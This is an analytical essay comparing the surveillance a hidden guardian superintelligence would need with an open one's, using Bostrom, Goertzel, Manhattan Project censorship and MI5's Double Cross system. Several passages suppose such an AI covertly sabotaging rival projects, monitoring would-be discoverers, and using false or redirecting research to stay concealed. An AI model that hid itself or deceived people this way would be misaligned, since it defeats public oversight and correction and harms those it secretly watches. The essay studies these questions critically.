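# Whether a hidden guardian superintelligence would have to watch people more than an open one

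## The question, and what counts as more surveillance

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that protects humanity from catastrophes such as an engineered virus or a second superintelligence with goals hostile to human life. To stop such threats in time, it has to watch what at least some people are doing. A *hidden guardian* conceals that it exists or that it intervenes. An *open guardian* is one whose protective role and rules the public knows. Either would be intrusive by present standards, but it is less obvious which would have to watch more people and see more of each person's life.

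### One task, in the open and in secret

Suppose a guardian's only job is to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival to it. A company decides to build one and starts buying advanced chips.

An open guardian publishes its rules. For example, anyone who gathers more than a stated number of chips must report them, and inspectors may visit the site. When a company breaks this rule, the guardian orders it to stop and explains why. Its engineers may be furious, and they may appeal or campaign to change the rule. But they know who stopped them and why, so they don't need to investigate.

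A hidden guardian cannot order a project to stop building a superintelligence, so it has to make the project fail in a way that looks like bad luck, such as a lost shipment of chips, a broken cooling system or an investor pulling out. Each failure leaves someone looking for an explanation. An engineer at the company wants to know why the cooling failed. An auditor working for the insurer notices similar breakdowns at four other firms and mentions them to a journalist. An intelligence officer, whose job is to suspect sabotage, opens a file on a foreign government. The auditor, the journalist and the officer aren't trying to build a superintelligence, but any of them could expose the guardian, so it has to track what they learn and whom they tell.

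The guardian now watches people for two purposes. *Watching for danger* is meant to stop a catastrophe, such as someone building the rival. *Watching for discovery* is meant only to stop people from finding out about the guardian.

### Bostrom's singleton and Goertzel's AI Nanny

The most general concept for such a power is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom expected improved surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make a singleton easier to form, and thought it might also keep one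 stable forever. A guardian able to stop every rival AI would be a singleton, or very close to one.

Bostrom left open whether people would know about a guardian superintelligence. He wrote that a machine singleton might make its presence "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants" and act only as a subtle enforcer of background conditions such as security. This falls short of full concealment, because people could know that the singleton exists without noticing it day to day, as most do with the agency that keeps their tap water clean.

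The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer to a design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that advancing technology lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, while people become less able to monitor it. He proposed a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and control of a very large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its mission and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It was meant to delay the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

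Goertzel did not say outright whether the public would know about the Nanny, though much of his design assumes it. He thought that some party could install one without asking everybody else's permission, or that the most powerful governments could cooperate to do it. He thought an open, international and democratic process would lower the odds of the builders adding a secret override for themselves. The Nanny would also have a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it was misreading its goals, which they could do only if they knew it existed. But one item on his list would suit a hidden guardian just as well. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". A machine could apply that test by predicting what people would think, without ever telling them.

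The physicist Max Tegmark later described twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and one of the things that varies among them is whether people know about the AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes them. In "Benevolent Dictator" everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules. In "Protector God" the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. In "Gatekeeper" the AI interferes as little as possible while preventing another superintelligence, which is the job in the example above. The summary does not specify whether people know about the Gatekeeper, which could in principle work either way.

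### The basic argument

The case for expecting more surveillance from a hidden guardian is short.

1. Every guardian must watch for danger, because it has to find the people building a rival before they finish.
2. A hidden guardian must also watch for discovery, because exposure would end its concealment.
3. Some of the people who could discover it threaten nobody. They include scientists, auditors, journalists and intelligence officers.
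4. An open guardian has no reason to watch those people.
5. So a hidden guardian watches more people than an open one that faces the same dangers.

Let *D* be the set of people whom a guardian must watch for danger, and *S* the set of people who could expose a hidden one. An open guardian watches everyone in *D*. A hidden guardian must also watch the people in *S* who are not in *D*. There are no such people if *D* already contains everybody, as it would under Bostrom's separate proposal for universal surveillance. Secrecy could then only make the guardian watch the same people more closely. For example, a system that checks every home for laboratory equipment would need to read a journalist's notes only if it also had a secret to keep. The argument also depends on *D* being the same in both cases. A defender of secrecy can dispute that, since people who do not suspect a watcher take fewer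 precautions against one.

Research on government secrecy gives some support to steps 2 and 3. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) borrows a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for disputes between private parties. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them but not what it is. It is deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats these as two ends of a scale, where a secret's position depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when. A hidden guardian is an extreme case of a deep secret. An open guardian can still keep shallow secrets, such as where its sensors are, as long as people know that it has sensors and what rules govern them.

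Unlike a shallow secret, a deep secret is lost once people learn that it exists, so Pozen expects the keepers of deep secrets to want "more elaborate and expensive protections". Outsiders can also piece together a secret from details that look harmless on their own, which intelligence analysts call mosaic-making. *S* is therefore larger than it first appears. It includes the repairman who knows only that one valve failed on one night, as well as the auditor who understands what the breakdowns mean.

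Watching people can itself add to the evidence that a hidden guardian exists. In *Surveillance Studies*, the sociologist Gary Marx (2015) points out that surveillance devices give off electrical, chemical and other traces, which technically competent adversaries may use to find them. If a guardian's instruments do the same, each sensor it installs to check whether people have discovered it gives them another thing to find. Marx was writing about human agencies, however, and a superintelligence might leave far fewer traces.

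Pozen's evidence has a similar limit. His claim that deep secrecy carries an extra burden is a theoretical prediction, which he concedes would be hard to test because nobody can compare known secrets with the ones that never came out. Some of his reasoning also concerns insiders. He suggests that officials who object to a deep secret have few people to complain to and may go straight to the press, as the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm did when he called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program. A guardian with no human staff would not have to contend with officials like Tamm, but it would still have to contend with the engineer and the auditor.

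### Four senses of "more"

So far "more" has meant more people, which is *breadth*. People who call surveillance pervasive also have other senses in mind. *Depth* is how much of each person's life the watcher sees. *Continuity* is how long the watching goes on, and whether it ever stops. The last sense is whether the people being watched know about the surveillance and whether they can contest it.

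Marx uses similar terms. He describes modern surveillance as more extensive and more intensive than the older kind, and also less visible, so people may not know they are being watched. He also distinguishes categorical surveillance, which covers everyone without cause, from particularized surveillance, which requires a reason to watch a particular person.

In practice, surveillance can have some of these qualities without the others. Marx mentions remote health monitoring in which the patient and a health agency receive the same signals at the same time. Such monitoring can run day and night and reveal a great deal about the patient's body, but it covers only one person, who knows about it. A national census covers everyone, but each household answers only a few questions once every several years.

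A recent American case shows how much these differences can matter. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. With no suspect, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. The warrant covered phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google then released more and more information about fewer and fewer users. The police ended up with three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and about two hours of data on his movements.

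The search in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) was categorical at the start, since it took in anyone who happened to be nearby, and it covered only two hours. In the earlier case of Carpenter, the police had followed one suspect through a much longer run of phone records, and the Court had stressed the "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach" of such data (quoted in Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court's Carpenter Decision Requires Warrant for Cell Phone Location Data*). The government argued that two hours was different, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the police had conducted a search, because even two hours of someone's movements can reveal deeply private things, and left a lower court to decide whether the search was reasonable.

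Breadth can mean how many people are recorded or how many have their records examined. The police read the data of a small number of people, but Google could answer them only because it had been recording the location of hundreds of millions of users, to within about 20 metres, every two minutes. Marx treats collection, analysis and use as separate stages of surveillance, and a guardian could record everyone while examining almost no one. Whether that counts as watching everyone depends on what protects the unread records. There could be a public rule about when an open guardian may look, but if the guardian is hidden, nobody outside can tell whether such a rule exists or whether the guardian keeps to it.

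Chatrie also learned what the police had done and took his objection to the Supreme Court. Pozen, following Scheppele, regards this as the main moral difference between the two kinds of secret. People can choose to press for a secret's contents only if they know the secret exists, and the target of a deep secret does not. The difference matters more if the guardian might be mistaken. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, a guardian's builders could easily get its goals slightly wrong, and a public that had never heard of it could not ask for a correction.

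A hidden guardian could therefore do better than an open one on one measure and worse on another. It might watch fewer people than a poorly run open inspectorate but leave everyone it watches without recourse.

### Three questions for each case

Neither kind of guardian exists, so the evidence has to come from human institutions, both secret programmes that protected something and open systems that inspect or restrict dangerous work. Asking the same three questions about each makes them comparable.

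- **Whom did the watchers watch, and how closely?** This covers breadth, depth and continuity. It includes the people whom the watchers had no reason to think dangerous.
- **How much of the watching served only to keep a secret?** A single intercepted letter may serve both purposes, so the useful test is counterfactual. If the secret had already been public, would the watchers still have needed to read the letter? If they would, it was watching for danger. If they would not, it was watching for discovery.
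- **What could the watched do because they knew?** They might correct an error, challenge a rule in court, or watch the watchers in return, as the writer David Brin proposes. They might also use the knowledge to evade. Marx notes that publicity about a surveillance system can alert committed wrongdoers, who then hide or move elsewhere, so an honest answer has to count what openness gives to them as well.

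## The wartime atomic bomb: a secret given away by silence

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a useful first case because its secrecy began with a protective aim. The physicists who first asked for secrecy wanted to keep such a weapon from Nazi Germany. They were hiding a line of research, as a guardian would have to do if it wanted to stop people from building a dangerous rival. But physicists all over the world had been reading about the subject for more than a year before the Americans stopped publishing on it.

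### Szilard's attempt at voluntary silence

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist then living in New York, had feared something similar since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other.

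In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their first result, that fission releases neutrons.

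Szilard had meanwhile been arguing with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. At the end of March the group cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

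Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everybody would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. He also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. An American press release helped settle the matter by giving the French the mistaken impression that a team in Washington had already announced the same neutrons. That team had seen a different and harmless kind.

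On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens found in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that by the end of 1939 it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer.

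### The committee that screened American journals

Szilard kept trying. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. That spring, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it was very low. Carbon could therefore serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction keeps going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to do so. Later that spring, Louis Turner at Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

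The physicist Gregory Breit turned these favours into a system. He proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council in April 1940, and it was operating by the summer. Smyth described the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the American government released in 1945. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a subcommittee on uranium and then told the editors whether to print. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. The arrangement was voluntary, and the government took no part in it.

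Withholding the American figure for carbon may have had a large effect. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and gave up on using it. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Nobody in Germany seems to have noticed that the paper on carbon was missing. The absence of a single measurement is very hard to detect, especially for readers who already have a wrong number of their own. The committee also hardly had to watch anyone, because Turner and Fermi knew what they were withholding and why, and had agreed to do it. A hidden guardian could not write to Turner to ask him to withhold his paper. It would have to lose his manuscript or arrange a hostile review, and then watch where he sent the paper next.

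However, the committee could not take back what physicists had already printed. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), written by a Soviet physicist in February 1941, urged the military use of uranium and cited recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. The censorship itself was also reported in the press. TIME wrote that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little nonsecret research was left. This was a fairly shallow secret, since anyone who read the news could know about the censorship.

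### A list of forbidden words

Newspapers were harder to manage than physics journals, because there were far more of them and their editors did not know what to avoid. Officials had already been careful with words. Quist records in *Security Classification of Information* that they renamed the government's Section on Uranium "S-1" to keep "uranium" out of the name.

On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) reproduces it. Price asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission or atom smashing. He also asked them not to mention any military use of radium, heavy water or cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles), or any of a list of elements that included uranium, thorium,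 polonium and deuterium.

Like any censor who works through other people, Price had to tell editors which subjects to leave out. Most of them had probably never thought about heavy water, and now they knew that it worried their government. Each item on the list meant little alone, but a physicist who saw uranium, heavy water, cyclotrons and fission together in a wartime note about military uses could guess what sort of programme lay behind it. An enemy agent needed to see only one of some 13,000 copies. Rhenium and ytterbium may have been added as decoys. A vaguer list would have revealed less, but editors could not have followed it. Even with the detailed list, Manhattan Project staff counted 77 violations by September 1944.

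Editors who complied also left clues. After Pearl Harbor the phrase "uranium atom" almost vanished from the *New York Times* until 1944. In those years the paper mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher more often than real atom smashers. In August 1941 the *Times* had reported a complaint from the president of the National Association of Science Writers that scientists no longer dared to discuss uranium-235, the form of uranium that fissions most easily. A thriller writer, Albert Leffingwell, put that complaint into his novel *The Last Secret*, published in early 1944 under the name Dana Chambers. A physicist in the book mentions the official silence and explains that America and Germany are racing to release atomic energy. Much of the plot was nonsense, but Leffingwell had the central fact roughly right, and he seems to have got it largely from newspapers.

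### What Flerov noticed

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, working with Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything. The *Physical Review* published their finding. According to the science bookseller Ptak, the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but received no public attention after it appeared.

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet fission research stopped and Flerov joined the air force, but he kept thinking about chain reactions. In late December he travelled to Kazan to present his ideas to leading physicists, according to *Georgy Nikolaevich FLEROV*, a biography from JINR, the institute where he later worked. He also searched whatever foreign journals he could find for new work on uranium fission and chain reactions.

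Flerov found no such papers in the American, British or German journals, although they had appeared regularly before the war and physicists had answered only some of the obvious questions. He could think of no scientific reason for so many laboratories to drop the most exciting subject in physics at the same time. He concluded that their governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb.

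He wrote to senior physicists and officials, who did nothing, and then to Stalin. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates that letter to April 1942. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, summarizes its argument that nuclear weapons would revolutionize military technology and that it would be a disaster if other countries had them first.

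Historians who have worked with Russian sources say the Soviet bomb programme began more slowly than in the popular story, and that spies mattered more than Flerov did. The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) still gives the popular version, in which Stalin read Flerov's letter and "promptly" set up the programme.

Holloway describes the sequence in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. A Soviet agent in London passed the committee's report to Moscow, where it arrived by October 1941, several months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Holloway identifies the agent as John Cairncross, while Shamberg identifies him as Donald Maclean. Nobody acted on the report. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected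 that his British agents were feeding him disinformation. Further reports came in, including some about German work. In March 1942, according to Shamberg, Beria's ministry prepared a letter to Stalin that summarized the British findings. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Soviet project remained small until after Hiroshima, when he turned it into a crash programme.

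Shamberg says that Flerov's letter was not decisive and that officials just added it to the intelligence reports they already had. The *New York Review of Books* reviewer thinks it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference without the espionage.

That reduces Flerov's importance in Soviet history, but his inference was correct, and he was not the only one to make it. Shamberg reports that Leonid Kvasnikov, the officer in charge of scientific intelligence, also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium. He then asked Soviet intelligence stations in America, Britain, France and Germany to find out which research centres were doing the work. The missing papers gave him enough reason to send spies to look, whether or not they revealed anything about bombs.

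The gap was not obvious to everyone, though. German physicists could also see that journals were publishing fewer papers on fission, yet when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

### Whom the project watched

The Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and put it under General Leslie Groves. Keeping it secret also required concealment within the Army. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, John Lansdale, a lawyer turned army officer, visited the regional army commands and asked each to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the commanding general. He also set up a "quasi-clandestine" counterintelligence group inside the Pentagon, which used the cover name Investigation Review Branch and in practice answered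 to Groves.

By the middle of the war the project had intelligence offices in eleven places from New York to Pasadena. Undercover agents took jobs in its laboratories and plants and set up listening posts. Surveillance squads posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers carried hidden recorders and followed employees under suspicion and outsiders who had been in contact with staff. Leading scientists had bodyguards almost all the time. One intelligence officer, who distrusted the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended choosing guards who could also keep a check on him. Censors read the letters of Los Alamos residents.

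Much of this work seems to have concerned people who were merely careless. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports more than 1,500 investigations into leaks and loose talk after September 1943, and says most of the leaks were inadvertent. The National Counterintelligence Center counts only about a hundred instances of espionage, though the two figures do not cover quite the same kinds of case.

The investigators also interviewed reporters. In March 1944, after a holiday in New Mexico, John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a mysterious guarded city at Los Alamos under a scientist called Oppenheimer. Wellerstein considers it the most serious press leak of the war (*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, 2013). Raper did not know what the city was for, and repeated a rumour about a ray that could stop aircraft engines. Groves had him investigated and considered having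 him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. In Chicago, two intelligence officers questioned Abe Krash, a student editor, because his paper had printed a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. Krash learned the full reason only after Hiroshima. He later called the affair preposterous, since anyone in the university dining hall at lunch could see Fermi and Szilard eating there.

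The best-documented case involves Cleve Cartmill, a minor science-fiction writer in California. In 1943 he suggested a story about a "super-bomb" to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell had studied at MIT and followed everything in print about atomic energy. He sent Cartmill long technical explanations, which Cartmill copied almost word for word into "Deadline", published in the March 1944 issue.

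The New York Review of Science Fiction traces the investigation. On 8 March an agent visited Campbell's office and learned that Campbell had recently had lunch with an engineer at Bell Labs and with another writer, Will Jenkins. Investigators interviewed both men, who said that the story contained only public information. They then became interested in Jenkins's daughter, a scientist at Raytheon, because she had supplied some copper to Isaac Asimov, a chemist at a naval laboratory. The report also named his colleagues there, the writers Robert Heinlein and L. Sprague de Camp. In California another agent examined Cartmill's mail, noted the return addresses and got his postman to ask him about the story. None of these people was a spy. The security office at Oak Ridge eventually accepted that the information might be public, but objected to having it all in one convenient place. Campbell received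 a stern letter and ran no more stories about atomic war for the next year. In April 1945, after the *Superman* newspaper strip showed its hero walking out of a cyclotron smiling, the censors had references to atomic energy removed from the strip too.

If the public had already known that America was building atomic bombs, the investigators probably would not have wanted Cartmill's mail. They would still have had to protect the designs, and so to watch the people who knew them. But they would have had no reason to follow a pulp writer, or a student who had written a profile of a well-known physicist. By the test in the previous section, watching those two was watching for discovery. Groves would have objected that discovery was itself a danger, because Germany might have sped up its own work if it had known. A hidden guardian could likewise argue that anyone building a rival might speed up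 if they knew the guardian existed.

This surveillance did not stop the most damaging spies. The project caught Soviet informants at its laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but its security staff learned about the espionage at Los Alamos only after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came there with the British team, and David Greenglass, an army sergeant, had both passed information to Moscow. Both men were authorized to be there, and agents who searched for people talking about atoms were unlikely to find someone like Fuchs, who was careful not to reveal secrets to anyone but the Soviets.

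Groves's staff also investigated every breakdown, fire or equipment failure that they could not easily explain, in case it was sabotage. When the first large magnets at the Oak Ridge uranium plant failed, engineers took one apart and traced the fault to rust and dirt in its cooling system. The hidden guardian imagined earlier would break a company's cooling system and hope that the engineers blamed bad luck, but engineers on a project that already fears sabotage would start by looking for a culprit.

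### Filling the gap

Flerov's reasoning can be set out as a comparison of two probabilities. Let *B* be the claim that a secret bomb project exists and *E* the absence of fission papers. Then

odds of *B* after seeing *E* = odds of *B* before × P(*E* if *B* is true) / P(*E* if *B* is false).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Flerov initially thought a foreign project was 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. If there was a project, he had a 90% chance of finding no papers. But papers could also have disappeared without one, because the war had taken physicists away from their normal research. Smyth reports that this alone soon cut the number of papers reaching the American committee almost to nothing. If the chance of silence without a project was 30%, the fraction is 3 and Flerov should have ended up about 43% sure there was a project. Suppose instead that only fission papers had disappeared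 while the rest of nuclear physics kept publishing. The chance of silence without a project might then be 3%, which would make the fraction 30 and let him be 88% sure.

To stay hidden, a censor has to keep that fraction close to 1. It can make sure readers have an ordinary explanation for the gap, which the war partly provided for the Americans. Or it can fill the gap, as the Americans could have done by having Fermi publish dull papers on uranium every few months. Deception of this kind, which British intelligence practised in its Double Cross System, depends on knowing what the reader already believes. If the censor can do neither, it has to watch the readers. Price had no way to do that with Flerov, who was in the Soviet air force. A hidden guardian would have to identify the experts in each field it had tampered with and find out whether they had noticed.

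A false result is also hard to maintain in an experimental science. Suppose a guardian plants a paper in which a method for building a superintelligence fails, in order to suppress that method. A sceptical student may repeat the experiment and find that the method works. To prevent this, the guardian must spoil the student's experiment too, and every later one. The German error about carbon lasted because the Germans had made it themselves and had no American figure to compare it with.

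Still, a superintelligence could probably do much better than Breit and Price. It could identify dangerous lines of research before anybody had published on them, so readers would not notice that papers had stopped appearing. It also would not need to use falsehoods. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, had a similar problem when he received stolen results that he was not allowed to mention. According to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of work in meetings and seminars and let his colleagues do the research independently. The results held up because they were true. A guardian might similarly draw researchers away from a dangerous problem by offering them real discoveries about something else. It would then have fewer experts to watch, although it would still need to know enough about each of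 them to choose discoveries that would interest them.

The Americans also benefited from the fact that building a bomb took a huge industry. Soviet leaders knew about the bomb for years before they could make one. In August 1945 they did not even know where they would get the uranium, and by 1951 the Soviet effort involved more than 600,000 people. The need for such an industry also meant that post-war nuclear inspectors had materials and plants to check. Where a dangerous technology needs no such industry, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, one reader as alert as Flerov might be enough to cause a disaster.

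The Manhattan Project had to stay hidden only until August 1945, a little over five years after Breit's committee began its work. Wellerstein thinks the secret needed luck to last even that long, because so many clues were available. If a secret has a 5% chance of coming out each year, independent of other years, it has about a 77% chance of surviving for five years and an 8% chance of surviving for fifty. A guardian that wanted a 90% chance of staying hidden for a century would need to keep the yearly risk to about one in a thousand, even as the people it was hiding from got better at analysing data.

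## The Double Cross System: controlling what an adversary can learn

When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, nobody gave Flerov a false explanation for the silence, and he worked out the true one. British intelligence did more to control what Germany learned. MI5, the domestic security service, caught the spies Germany sent to Britain, persuaded some of them to change sides, and used their radios and secret ink to send back reports that British officials had approved. The best-known account is Masterman (1972), *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee in charge of those reports. He wrote the account for MI5 in the summer of 1945, and the government later let him publish it. He claimed that for most of the war the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

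Any docker in Southampton could count ships, and MI5 could not watch every docker. If Masterman was right, it did not have to, because it controlled the agents who would have reported the count to Berlin. A hidden guardian might hope to avoid a great deal of surveillance in the same way.

### Turning a spy

The first wartime double agent was an electrical engineer codenamed Snow, who had dealt with both British and German intelligence before the war. The police detained him in September 1939, and he told them where he had hidden the transmitter the Germans had given him. Officers installed it in his cell at Wandsworth Prison, and he sent his first controlled message from there. The Germans later used details Snow had supplied to forge identity cards for other spies, and the cards helped MI5 recognize them.

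More than 25 of these newcomers landed between September and November 1940, mostly by parachute or small boat. They had poor documents, faulty radios and about £200 each, which was apparently meant to last until Germany invaded. MI5 could use a captured parachutist only if the case met four conditions. Officers had to catch him before he could report to Germany. The arrest had to have almost no witnesses, in case the story reached the newspapers. The man had to accept that working for Britain would save his life. And MI5 had to understand his code well enough to send convincing messages. Many promising cases failed one of these conditions. Britain executed some of the other spies, partly because the Germans would not have believed that all their agents had landed safely.

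A single turned parachutist could occupy a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper. The case officer had to know his man well enough to predict his moods. MI5 learned this in January 1941, when a parachutist codenamed Summer half-strangled his only guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe, hoping to cross the sea to Europe, but the motorcycle broke down. If he had escaped, he could have told the Germans about Snow's organization as well as his own case. MI5 therefore watched men like Summer extremely closely, but there were few of them. It had files on about 120 double agents, and many of those cases never developed.

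A new agent had to send accurate but fairly harmless reports for months, and sometimes for years, until the Germans trusted him. If they asked about factories in Wolverhampton, he or a substitute went there and looked at them as cautiously as a real spy would, so that the report contained only what a spy could have noticed. MI5 saved the important lie for a moment when telling it would be worth losing the agent.

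### What the Twenty Committee released

Accurate reports help the enemy, so the Twenty Committee decided how much truth Britain could safely give away. Its name comes from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. The committee met every week from January 1941 to May 1945, 226 times in total. Its members came from MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the armed forces and the civil side of home defence. The firmest rule was that no message went to Germany without written approval from a competent authority.

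Masterman illustrates the procedure with the airfield at Northolt, which the Germans might ask about in a questionnaire. MI5 would first find out what a spy could see there. The Air Ministry would then go through the draft and might cross out three quarters of it. The case officer had to make what was left look like the work of a diligent spy. He also had to check it against everything the agent had said before, and the files on one agent, Snow, eventually filled 35 volumes. Finally, he had to compare it with what the other agents were saying. Two agents would both come under suspicion if they contradicted each other on an obvious fact, and they might also come under suspicion if their reports were too alike.

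In 1942 the army command responsible for defending Britain asked whether the agents were giving away too much good information, and whether it might be better to drop them and make the Germans start again. Britain was then still on the defensive and had no large plan to hide.

### Garbo and the Normandy landings

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who hated both fascism and communism, was the agent who eventually justified the effort. The British turned him down when he offered to spy for them in January 1941. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he could get to England, but went to Lisbon instead and spent nine months writing reports about Britain using a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable. He made some odd mistakes, such as claiming that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*.

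The Germans believed him anyway. When he invented a convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, they made elaborate preparations to intercept it. British codebreakers read the orders, and in April 1942 the British smuggled him into England. MI5 gave him the codename Garbo and a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two men had invented 27 sub-agents, each with a life story.

One of these imaginary people lived in Liverpool, where a real spy could hardly have missed the preparations for the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942. MI5 had him fall ill and die rather than simply go quiet, as the American physicists had done. An obituary appeared in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathies to his widow.

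By the spring of 1944 the Allies could no longer hide that they would invade northern France somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk, but they could still mislead the Germans about exactly where and when. They planned to suggest that the main attack would come late and near Calais, and then, once troops had landed in Normandy, that the Normandy landing was only the first attack.

Garbo and other double agents reported small details, such as the location of a headquarters or the movement of a division, and left German staff officers to conclude that a large army group was in south-east England, opposite Calais. Only some of its troops existed. Early on 6 June Garbo warned that the invasion was coming, too late to help the defenders but early enough to improve his reputation with the Germans.

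Three days later he sent the message MI5 had been preparing him to send. He said that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the landings, though the true number was about 50. He also said that none of the army group in the south-east was fighting in Normandy, so the attack there must be a diversion. According to Dunton, in *GARBO*, the report reached Hitler. Two German armoured divisions moved towards the Calais area, and an infantry division that had apparently been heading for Normandy was recalled. About seven divisions stayed near Calais for two weeks when the Allies had expected them in Normandy. On 29 July Garbo learned that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

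The Germans kept believing the story because most of it was true. When real units crossed to France, the Germans could confirm from prisoners that Garbo and his colleagues had described them correctly. This gave the Germans more reason to believe in the units that never arrived.

### How the British knew it was working

A lie sent through a double agent is worse than useless if the enemy knows about him, because the enemy can work out what the lie is meant to hide. If the Germans had known that Garbo worked for MI5, his insistence on Calais would have pointed them to Normandy.

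Let *p* be the probability that the enemy trusts the agent, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it reads him in reverse. Sending the lie is worthwhile only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If revealing that Normandy was the real target would have done three times as much harm as the deception could do good, MI5 needed to be more than 75% sure that the Germans trusted Garbo.

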